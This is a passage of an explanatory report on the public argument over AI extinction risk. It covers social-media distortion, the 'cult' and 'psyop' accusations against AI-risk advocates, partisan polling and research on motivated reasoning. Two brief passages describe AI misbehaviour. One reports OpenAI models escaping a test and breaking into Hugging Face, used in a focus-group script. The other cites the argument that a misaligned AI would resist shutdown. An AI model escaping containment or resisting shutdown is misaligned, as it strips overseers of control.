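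Readers then assume that what they see is typical. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, summarises evidence that users see more moral outrage in posts than the writers express. In three studies with 1,090 Americans, participants guessed on average that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. Platform data suggest that 3–7% of users produce most harmful content. People who overestimated the number of toxic users also felt worse and thought the country was in greater moral decline, but telling them the facts helped.

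Each side of the AI dispute has good reason to find the other extreme. Advocates who read the replies to a video see comments from people angry enough to write, while critics see the clips of advocates that other critics found alarming enough to share. Most of the public belongs to neither group. Many people are as excited as they are concerned about AI, a view that is unlikely to go viral.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

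In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, changing how many hostile posts people saw did not change their views, as it should have if such posts distort them. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Facebook users in that group saw less uncivil content but became no less polarised.

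Experiments on X have found larger effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Feelings about the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more.

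Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, instead switched users between X's algorithm and a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on made some of their political opinions more conservative but did not measurably change how they felt about the other party. Turning it off had no comparable effect. These results differ from Piccardi's, probably because switching the whole algorithm changes many things at once, while the browser extension changed only the hostile posts.

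None of these experiments measured opinions about AI. Two points out of 100 is a small change, but it was measured over only ten days, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up or fade over years. Harris, Rathje and colleagues (2023) point out that most research linking social media to polarisation is correlational, so it can't establish whether social media causes polarisation.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) dispute that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. In the research they reviewed, most people saw little false or inflammatory content, and exposure was concentrated among a small fringe who sought it out. People who follow the AI dispute closely, including advocates who read every reply to their own posts, probably see far more hostility than an ordinary viewer.

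## Why are AI-risk advocates called brainwashed, a cult or a psyop?

People who call AI-risk advocates brainwashed, paid or part of a psyop are making three different accusations, and answering one may not answer the others. Research on religious movements gives little support to the idea that a group can replace a person's beliefs against their will. The critics have better evidence that part of the AI-risk movement is close-knit and that a few groups on its fringes did serious harm. This evidence is a reason to give less weight to agreement inside those circles, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

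### Three accusations

| Accusation | Usual words | What it puts in doubt | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker is sincere but indoctrinated | "Brainwashed", "cult" | The speaker's judgement | Signs that the speaker reached the view independently or takes objections seriously |
| The speaker is lying for pay | "Shill", "grifter" | The speaker's honesty | A financial sacrifice, or the same opinion before any payment |
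| Somebody has manipulated the audience | "Psyop", "propaganda" | Whether public worry is genuine | Worry that began before the campaign |

An employee who gives up valuable shares to warn the public is probably not lying for money. But the sacrifice doesn't rule out indoctrination, because indoctrinated people make sacrifices too. A hostile critic may even treat it as evidence of indoctrination.

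"Psyop" is short for "psychological operation", a military term for an attempt to influence what a population thinks or does. According to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), Elon Musk used the term for the warning that spread in September 2026. A speaker's sincerity doesn't settle this accusation either, since a sincere person can unknowingly serve someone else's campaign.

Critics often combine the accusations. An advocate can be both sincere and paid, as most clergy are. But calling the same advocate brainwashed and a fraud is contradictory, because nobody can sincerely believe a statement and be lying about it.

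### Where the idea of brainwashing comes from

Brainwashing is the disputed idea that outside manipulation can replace a person's beliefs against their will. The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word into English in 1950 to explain how the Chinese government seemed to win people's cooperation. Hunter was also a propagandist and intelligence agent, and psychologists and historians later criticised the accuracy of his reports.

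The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied the subject more carefully. From 1953 he interviewed former captives of the Chinese, along with 15 Chinese people who had fled after indoctrination at universities. His 1961 book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, describes common features of these environments, including control over what people read and hear, pressure to confess, and jargon that discourages further thought.

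Hunter and Lifton were writing about a state that could imprison people. In the 1970s, campaigners against "cults" applied the idea of brainwashing to new religions in the West. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes how "deprogrammers" kidnapped adult converts and held them until they renounced their faith. The campaigners won much more sympathy after November 1978, when the preacher Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died at Jonestown in Guyana, many of them by drinking cyanide.

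After Jonestown, the press tended to lump very different movements together as cults. In January 1979 a survey asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of religious movements, one of which the researchers had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented one, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it.

The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the brainwashing claim on the Unification Church, whose members were popularly known as Moonies. She interviewed members for eight hours or more, lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Her 1984 book on the study became a standard argument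 against the idea of brainwashing. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential recruits found much the same.

Barker's critics thought it remarkable that nearly 4% of the people at the workshops were still members two years later, given that the event was short and led to full-time commitment. They also pointed out that the church recruited more systematically in California than in London. These are fair reasons to think that pressure works on some people, and Barker thought that converts joined through some combination of their own choice and their surroundings. But neither objection shows that the techniques were irresistible, since nine people in ten resisted them.

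People who dispute a charge of brainwashing risk being accused too. Because of Barker's findings, a British anti-cult group and journalists who relied on it accused her of being a Moonie or an apologist for cults.

Psychologists and psychiatrists were more sympathetic to the idea of brainwashing than sociologists were. In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Margaret Singer, a leading theorist of cults, to chair a task force on the subject. In 1987 it declined to endorse the task force's report, which it found insufficiently rigorous, but it took no position on whether brainwashing exists. Barker noted that supporters of the theory relied heavily on former members who had been through deprogramming. Members who had left on their own were much less hostile to their old movements.

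Most sociologists of religion still reject brainwashing as an explanation of why people join cults. A minority of scholars, and many people who treat former members, defend narrower ideas such as coercive control, in which threats, isolation or lack of sleep make it hard to leave or to think clearly. The general public is less skeptical. In a survey of 383 people in Nevada, cited by Richardson in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, 78% said they believed in brainwashing and 30% thought it was needed to make someone join a religious cult.

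The accusation also changes the subject. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins observes that it shifts debate from a group's nature and goals to how the group recruits. The same thing happens when a discussion of whether people could control a superhuman AI turns into one about who the speaker's friends are.

### Why opponents look biased

People who call an advocate brainwashed are usually trying to explain why somebody who lives in the same world has reached a conclusion that seems absurd to them, not drawing on Barker's research. In the 1990s the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described a tendency they called naive realism, in which people assume that they see the world as it is and that other reasonable people with the same information will agree. If somebody who knows the facts still disagrees, they conclude that something must be distorting that person's view. *Objectivity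 in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) lists explanations that partisans can give for an opponent's error, including self-interest, peer pressure and "media brainwashing".

People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In a 2002 study, Emily Pronin and two colleagues described eight biases to Stanford students and asked how prone they and the "average American" were to each. The students rated themselves less prone to all eight. Travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar answers when they compared themselves with other travellers, so the result wasn't just due to elite students looking down on everyone else.

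In another of these experiments, pairs of people took a fake test of "social intelligence" and received made-up scores. Those with high scores thought the test was reasonably valid, and those with low scores thought it wasn't. The participants then read about self-serving bias and suspected it more in their partner's opinion of the test than in their own.

The basic finding has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung et al., 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 969 people in all. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by one standard deviation, according to FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications. They also rated themselves as having fewer ordinary shortcomings, by about a third of a standard deviation. This second difference, which the original study hadn't found,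 suggests that self-flattery accounts for part of the effect.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute another part of this to introspection. People look for bias by examining their own thoughts, but bias is mostly unconscious, so they find none and conclude that they are being fair. When others say they have looked and found no bias in themselves, listeners give it little weight. An advocate who says "I have thought hard about this and nobody indoctrinated me" is therefore unlikely to persuade people.

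In one study, Stanford students gave their views on ten issues and then read an anonymous student's answers. The more they disagreed with the other student, the fewer good reasons they thought that student had (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was much more weakly correlated with suspicion of bias (0.18). If the same is true of arguments about AI, many people who say "cult" may have no firm theory about how advocates came to their beliefs, and may just be unable to think of a good reason for believing that AI will kill everyone.

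People can also see their own experience as a source of knowledge while outsiders see it as a source of bias. Arab and Jewish students each thought that belonging to their own group did more to enlighten people about the Middle East, and less to bias them, than belonging to the other group. Similarly, a researcher may cite ten years of work on AI safety as a reason to listen, while a critic may think that ten years among like-minded people have biased the researcher.

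Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, studied how people see and respond to those who disagree with them. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* summarises their experiments. In one, participants read a university president's views on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, whether her position was moderate or extreme. In another, participants chose how to deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. If a psychological profile portrayed the senator as prone to bias, they were more willing to attack the senator's credibility and less willing to listen. Finally, participants who faced an aggressive opponent judged that opponent more biased and felt more inclined to respond aggressively.

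Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes a related experiment in which people led to see suicide terrorists as biased favoured bombing, while those led to see them as objective favoured negotiation. Such a spiral could start when people call advocates a cult, or when advocates respond by calling every sceptic a shill. Participants in these experiments mostly said what they would do in imagined situations, so the results may overstate the effect on how people behave towards someone they know.

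The spiral is hard to stop by pointing out the bias. In *I AM Being Fair*, participants heard an explanation of how liking someone distorts judgement but still failed to correct for it when asked. Pronin reports more success from teaching people that introspection is unreliable. This eliminated the blind spot, but it was unclear whether people then tried to correct their biases.

None of this research shows that accusations of bias are false. When students predicted how they and their classmates would respond to a campus charity drive, they were right that their classmates would act partly out of self-interest, but wrong to think that they themselves wouldn't. A critic may likewise be right that friends and an employer have influenced an advocate, and wrong only in thinking that critics are free of such influence.

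### The evidence for a cult

In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a music hall in Berkeley, California, for the Secular Solstice, the rationalist community's main annual ceremony. A 28-person choir sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one. Duncan writes that at the darkest point the organiser told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The audience included people who work for organisations that build AI or try to contain it.

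Duncan argues that the public needs to understand this subculture to judge its warnings, because its alumni hold jobs at AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund much of the work. Friendships, marriages and feuds connect them. A ceremony about death isn't evidence of coercion, since funerals are also ceremonies about death. But if someone's friends, employer and partner all share a belief, they could lose a great deal by giving it up. This argument is stronger than the claim of brainwashing because it requires only ordinary social pressure.

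Other critics focus on money. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". Torres cites the purchase of an $18.5 million mansion in Oxfordshire for conferences, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor until his fraud came to light, who is serving 25 years in prison. These are reasons to distrust the movement's judgement about money and its leaders' claims to modesty, but they don't show that its members can't think for themselves. It is more relevant that many AI-risk groups rely on a few large donors, since people who need grants may avoid conclusions their funders dislike.

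The most serious evidence concerns abuse. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the writer Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that grew out of the rationalist community. One of them, nicknamed the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Brennan also describes a research organisation where colleagues spent many hours at a time analysing each other's minds, and some came to believe in demons. In *The Zizians*, Max Read, a journalist outside the movement, also calls rationalism a "breeding ground" for cult-like groups.

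Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, including former partners and clients. The interviewees were unusually candid with someone so close to the community, but that closeness also means the account may be biased. In Brennan's account, the community's founding essays seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve people's problems and give them a part in saving the world. Some of the people drawn to that promise are poor, ill or alone, and they want an authority who can remake them. Those who expect AI to end humanity but lack the skills to work on the problem may attach themselves to any project that seems to help.

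Academics often treat a cult's beliefs as a cover for threats and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed and said that the beliefs themselves did much of the damage. If they are right, belief in existential risk from AI is partly responsible, because it can make a quarrel about groceries feel as though humanity depends on it. But Brennan blames the Zizians' violence on an obscure theory of decision-making under which they should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, since it has no former members to interview.

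### How far the evidence goes

Brennan also thinks that the rationalist community as a whole works remarkably well. Groups with a practical goal, such as writing software or publishing papers, tended to stay healthy, while groups that spent their time analysing each other did not. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Nobody seems to have compared the rate of abuse among rationalists with the rate in churches, start-ups or political parties. Ten interviews with people connected to troubled groups can help explain what went wrong in those groups, but they can't show how common such groups are.

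Lifton's criteria are a fairer way to judge these groups than the label "cult". The worst cases Brennan describes meet several of them, including isolation from outsiders and long sessions in which members had to expose their thoughts. The wider AI-risk movement has plenty of jargon, but it publishes its arguments on public websites where anyone can criticize them. Its members also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and some work at Anthropic while others campaign against it.

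Gyges (2026) makes the charge most bluntly, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, and describes everyone else in AI safety as "in effect, a smokescreen" for a core group around Eliezer Yudkowsky. That makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, because even a professor with no ties to Berkeley counts as part of the smokescreen. Gyges has better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited him with getting many people interested in human-level AI and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. But Yudkowsky wants companies like OpenAI to stop, so this influence is weak evidence that he indoctrinates people.

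Many people who fear extinction from AI also came to that view from outside the rationalist community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, made their careers in academic machine learning. They aren't wholly independent witnesses, because the movement's arguments had circulated in the field for years before they spoke out. Still, both changed their minds late in distinguished careers, which makes them a poor fit for the picture of recruits under social pressure.

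How people came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If someone believed that smoking causes cancer only because a strict church taught them so, smoking would still cause cancer. But how people came to a belief does affect how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. If 500 people in one social circle expect a catastrophe, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of 500 people who worked it out separately. The cult charge therefore somewhat weakens the argument that so many clever people can't all be wrong, but not the argument that a capable AI system with the wrong goal would resist shutdown.

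Some critics seem to recognise the difference. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee, known on X as "roon", who uses the cult label but also calls Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and takes his statements about AI seriously.

Critics have interests too. Musk owns an AI company that competes with Anthropic, and Torres asks readers of the article to become paying subscribers. Advocates sell books and apply for grants. These interests are reasons to check what each person says, but they don't show that anyone is wrong.

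### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) cites court documents alleging that he opposed AI and had written of "our impending extinction". Within three days, gunfire hit the home. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that authorities attributed the first attack, but not the second, to hatred of AI.

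*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how attention turned to the groups that campaign against advanced AI. One of them, PauseAI, said that the man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) adds that he received a warning for it. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

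Critics see the attack as proof that telling people they are about to die drives some of them to violence. The link is plausible. If the allegations are true, the attacker acted out of fear of extinction, and a person who thinks everybody's life is at stake can justify almost anything. Several of Brennan's interviewees worried about this kind of reasoning, and Brennan recommends that rationalists talk more about things people shouldn't do even when they have a very good argument for doing them.

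But one attack is weak evidence of the message's usual effect. Millions of people have watched videos about extinction from AI, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. A single case also can't show whether the warnings made the man angry or gave his existing anger a target. PauseAI says that it uses only peaceful methods, such as petitions, and that isolated individuals become more dangerous when people with real concerns have no peaceful outlet. That argument clearly serves the group's interests. It is plausible, but the attack doesn't support it, because the accused man had access to a peaceful group.

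Critics also quote Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* essay, which Gyges reproduces. Yudkowsky argued in it that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large AI training runs. He was describing how governments should enforce an international agreement, not telling individuals to attack people. A reader can think the policy is reckless and still not hold him responsible for a firebomb.

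A true warning can provoke a violent person, so any part the warnings played in the attack has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. But it does give advocates a reason to be careful about naming individuals as the cause of everyone's death. Altman made a similar appeal within hours of the attack, when he published a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping to dissuade "the next person".

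### Are the sceptics paid or deluded?

Advocates make similar accusations against people who dismiss the risk, whom they suspect of taking industry money or of having absorbed the industry's view of itself.

Some people who promote AI or attack its critics have probably been paid to do so, as the influencer campaigns of 2026 suggest. That is a reason to distrust those influencers, but not a computer scientist who has no such contract and doubts that current methods will lead to human-level intelligence. Many researchers held that opinion before the campaigns began.

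People also tend to overestimate how much money influences others and underestimate how much it influences themselves. In experiments described by Pronin, an offer of payment did not affect students' plans to give blood, but the students assumed it would affect their peers. Doctors recognise that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but believe that they personally resist. An optimistic engineer with shares in an AI company and a pessimistic safety researcher on a grant may be just as sure that money has nothing to do with their views.

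It is also somewhat plausible that sceptics are sincere but deluded. An engineer whose friends, salary and hopes all depend on AI would have a lot to lose by deciding that the work is too dangerous to continue. Duncan sees the same kind of social pressure among the people at the Solstice. This pressure might explain why an engineer isn't worried, but, as with the people at the Solstice, it doesn't show that the engineer is wrong.

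Neither side has good evidence that its opponents have manipulated the public on a large scale. Americans were worried about AI before the advocates started paying for videos, and their worry has not fallen since the industry started advertising in late 2025. Perhaps it would have risen faster without the advertising, but nobody has measured that.

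## Does political identity decide who believes the warning?

Political identity influences whether people believe AI could end humanity, but doesn't determine it. American liberals are now clearly more worried than conservatives, which wasn't the case in 2023. Yet most people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 also see at least a moderate risk, and the parties disagree more about regulation and the environment than about safety. Psychologists dispute how much of the gap comes from group loyalty and how much from differences in prior beliefs.

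### A gap that was not there in 2023

According to YouGov, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Most of the change probably came after spring 2026, because concern among all Americans was about the same then as in 2023. A large rise among liberals before then would have required concern to fall among other people. But a partisan gap already existed in February and March 2026, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

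Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to give the worried answer to a milder question, whether they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center reported in November 2025 that the parties had drawn level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. So worry about AI has not been consistently higher on the left.

The political news organisation Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, just after an Anthropic researcher's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Of those polled, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26%, the largest of the three groups, called it moderate.

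Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The most alarmed answer, "almost certain", was equally common in both groups, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

Harris and Trump voters differed somewhat more on what to do. Harris voters preferred pausing development to continuing it by 58% to 28%. Trump voters also preferred a pause, despite the president's opposition to slowing down, but only by 44% to 40%. They put more weight on staying ahead of China (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

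The gap is 10 points in Politico's poll and 17 in YouGov's. Politico compares the two candidates' voters, many of whom are moderates, while YouGov compares liberals with conservatives, who are further apart. This alone could explain the difference. The wording may matter too. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about YouGov's 2023 result, objected that "concerned" is ambiguous. A liberal and a conservative who agree about the odds could still answer differently if one is more inclined to express alarm.

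### Where the parties differ

In other 2026 polls, the size of the gap depends on the subject. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the party figures for AP-NORC's September poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports who considers the risks of AI very serious. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, measured whether they prioritized safety or innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also broke down its summer survey by party.

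| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned about technology's effect on the environment | 75% | 39% | 36 | YouGov, February–March |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov, September |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow, September |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
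| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 | YouGov, February–March |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI*, September |
| AI will be bad for the country over ten years | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Concerned about technology's effect on moral values | 63% | 75% | −12 | YouGov, February–March |

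The widest gap is over the environment, which divided the parties long before ChatGPT. Republicans worry more than Democrats about moral values, another old dividing line. People seem to apply their existing concerns to AI, and extinction from AI was not one of either party's usual concerns, at least in the spring.

The figures on safety are less impressive than they look, because few people will tell a pollster that they put safety second. But the AP-NORC poll also found broad support for controlling AI. About eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Labow found similar shares in both parties, though Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China. A voter can want AI kept under control and also want America to build it first, but somebody will have to choose between these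 aims if they conflict.

Republicans also support rules on AI, despite their usual dislike of regulation. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, surveyed voters in June, September and November 2025 on whether the federal government should override state AI laws. Its paper *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes overwhelming opposition to doing so in both parties.

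Concern can spread without dividing the parties further, as it has with data centres. In the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. People probably need less guidance from politicians to form a view of a local data centre than of superhuman AI.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll the same month, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026).

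### Judging experts by their conclusions

Identity-protective cognition means weighing evidence in a way that protects the beliefs that mark someone as a member of their group. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, who did most to develop the idea, points out that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no measurable effect on the climate. But that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. It can therefore make sense for each person to agree with the people around them, even if everyone suffers when a whole society reasons this way.

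In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whether people apply this to experts. They first measured the values of 1,500 American adults on two scales, one from respect for hierarchy to a preference for equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. "Hierarchical individualists", who tend to be conservative, dislike restrictions on business and respect traditional authority. "Egalitarian communitarians", who tend to be liberal, distrust both business and traditional authority.

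Participants then imagined that a friend was trying to make up his mind about global warming, nuclear waste or the right to carry a concealed handgun. The friend planned to read a book on the subject and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy expert. Participants saw the author's photograph and an outstanding CV, with a doctorate and a professorship at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read an excerpt from the book. Some read one arguing that the risk was high and others read one arguing that it was low, with everything else about the author kept the same.

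When the author wrote that humans were causing dangerous warming, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same author doubted the danger, hierarchical individualists were much more likely to accept him and egalitarian communitarians were less likely to. The other two topics produced similar divisions.

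If people judge experts by whether they agree with them, people on both sides can count up the experts they know of and sincerely conclude that science supports them. A viewer who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd could decide that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who warns of it, must have lost his judgement. Someone who shares Hinton's concern could just as easily decide that Yann LeCun doesn't understand the problem.

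In a second study, *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and numeracy and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. If people dismissed climate change because they didn't understand science, those with higher test scores should have rated the risk higher.

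People who scored higher on scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. But the pattern differed by group. Higher scorers worried a little more among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups were furthest apart where both understood science best. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people with better reasoning skills use them to defend their group's position.

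The second study is correlational, so it can't show that reasoning skill widened the gap. For example, people who know more science also follow more news, and may simply know better what their side believes.

### The same pattern without bias

James Druckman and Mary McGrath challenge this interpretation in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). They argue that people who want to be accurate can behave just like people protecting an identity if their prior beliefs differ or they disagree about which sources are reliable.

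Suppose, for example, that two viewers see a stranger with an excellent CV, and both give an 80% chance that the stranger is a reliable expert. Both assume that on questions such as whether AI is dangerous, reliable experts are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones half the time. One viewer is 90% sure that AI is dangerous, and the other is only 10% sure. The stranger then says that it is dangerous.

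Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives what each should now think of the stranger. For the sceptic, the chance that a reliable expert would say this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, against 0.5 for an unreliable one. The sceptic's trust should therefore become

(0.8 × 0.18) ÷ (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.59.

The same calculation for the worried viewer gives 0.87. The two viewers have the same evidence about the expert's CV, yet they now disagree about the expert by 28 percentage points, and neither has made a mistake. By the same rule, the sceptic's estimate that AI is dangerous rises from 10% to 34%, even though the sceptic now trusts the speaker less. So a critic who criticises an advocate in the comments may have been partly persuaded.

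Kahan's first study can't rule out this explanation, because it measured how people rated the author, not whether they had moved closer to his view. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the point more generally in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Researchers usually compare people's reactions to information that suits their party and information that doesn't. But Democrats and Republicans also differ in what they believed beforehand, and this design can't separate the effect of party loyalty from the effect of those beliefs.

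Kahan's supporters reasonably reply that identity may have shaped the prior beliefs themselves. If the sceptic's 10% came from wanting to agree with friends, careful updating preserves that bias. The criticism shows that these experiments can't measure how much harm identity does, but it doesn't show that identity is harmless.

Attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found in American survey data that people with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised on climate change, evolution and stem cell research. They found little sign of this on nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had not become party issues. Kahan and colleagues had also reported that people who are good with numbers are especially biased when they read statistics about gun control, but Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no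 association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

Focus groups on AI risk show that the two explanations are hard to separate in practice. In July and August 2026 the messaging firm Engagious played scripts to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people who run AI companies would be convincing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

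For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Participants stopped treating the danger as conjecture, and many were horrified. Conservatives may have resisted the first script because it threatened their identity, or they may have had good reason to doubt technology executives, in which case a real event was better evidence. The groups were small, and the firm changed other parts of the script too, so the improvement can't be credited to the Hugging Face account alone.

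The participants supported the six safety policies in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### What party leaders can change

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about what people on their side believe. In the classic experiment, published as *Party over Policy* in 2003, Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a proposal for welfare payments. The generous version paid a family with one child nearly $800 a month, and the harsh version paid $250. When students did not know which party supported the proposal, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one.

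When the students were told where the parties stood, the policy's content almost stopped mattering. Liberals supported the harsh policy if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did. The students again showed the bias blind spot, saying that the details and their own values had decided their view and that party would influence other people more.

Cohen's result suggests that an argument about AI would not persuade Republicans once Trump had rejected it. Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand tested that idea in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023). They gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, using 48 messages. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position.

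The leaders influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive with the leader's opposition as without it. Participants seemed to add the two together as separate pieces of information. If a message would normally move Republicans five points towards a policy and Trump's opposition moves them eight points away, they end up three points further away, but still five points closer than they would have been without the message. An advocate who sees only the final poll could wrongly conclude that the argument had failed.

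The two results are less contradictory than they seem, since Cohen's students, like Tappin's participants, followed their party. Tappin and colleagues dispute the further claim that party loyalty stops people from responding to arguments. Their study is the better guide to real politics because it used many current issues and a far larger sample. However, it measured opinions immediately after participants read the messages, and it required them to read those messages, whereas party supporters can ignore an unwelcome video.

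Party cues also vary in strength. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which people relied less on their party when they had information about the policy, but not when they were prompted to think harder. Chong and Mullinix, in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that information matters most when a policy has no obvious place on the left or right. Many proposals about AI, such as testing models before release, fit that description better than taxes or abortion do.

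Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* also found, in three survey experiments, that a party's endorsement lost much of its influence when participants learned that lobbyists and donors were behind it. Opponents of AI regulation have given large sums to political committees, and these donations could reduce Republican leaders' influence on voters who hear about them. Anthropic's donations to the other side leave Democrats open to the same suspicion.

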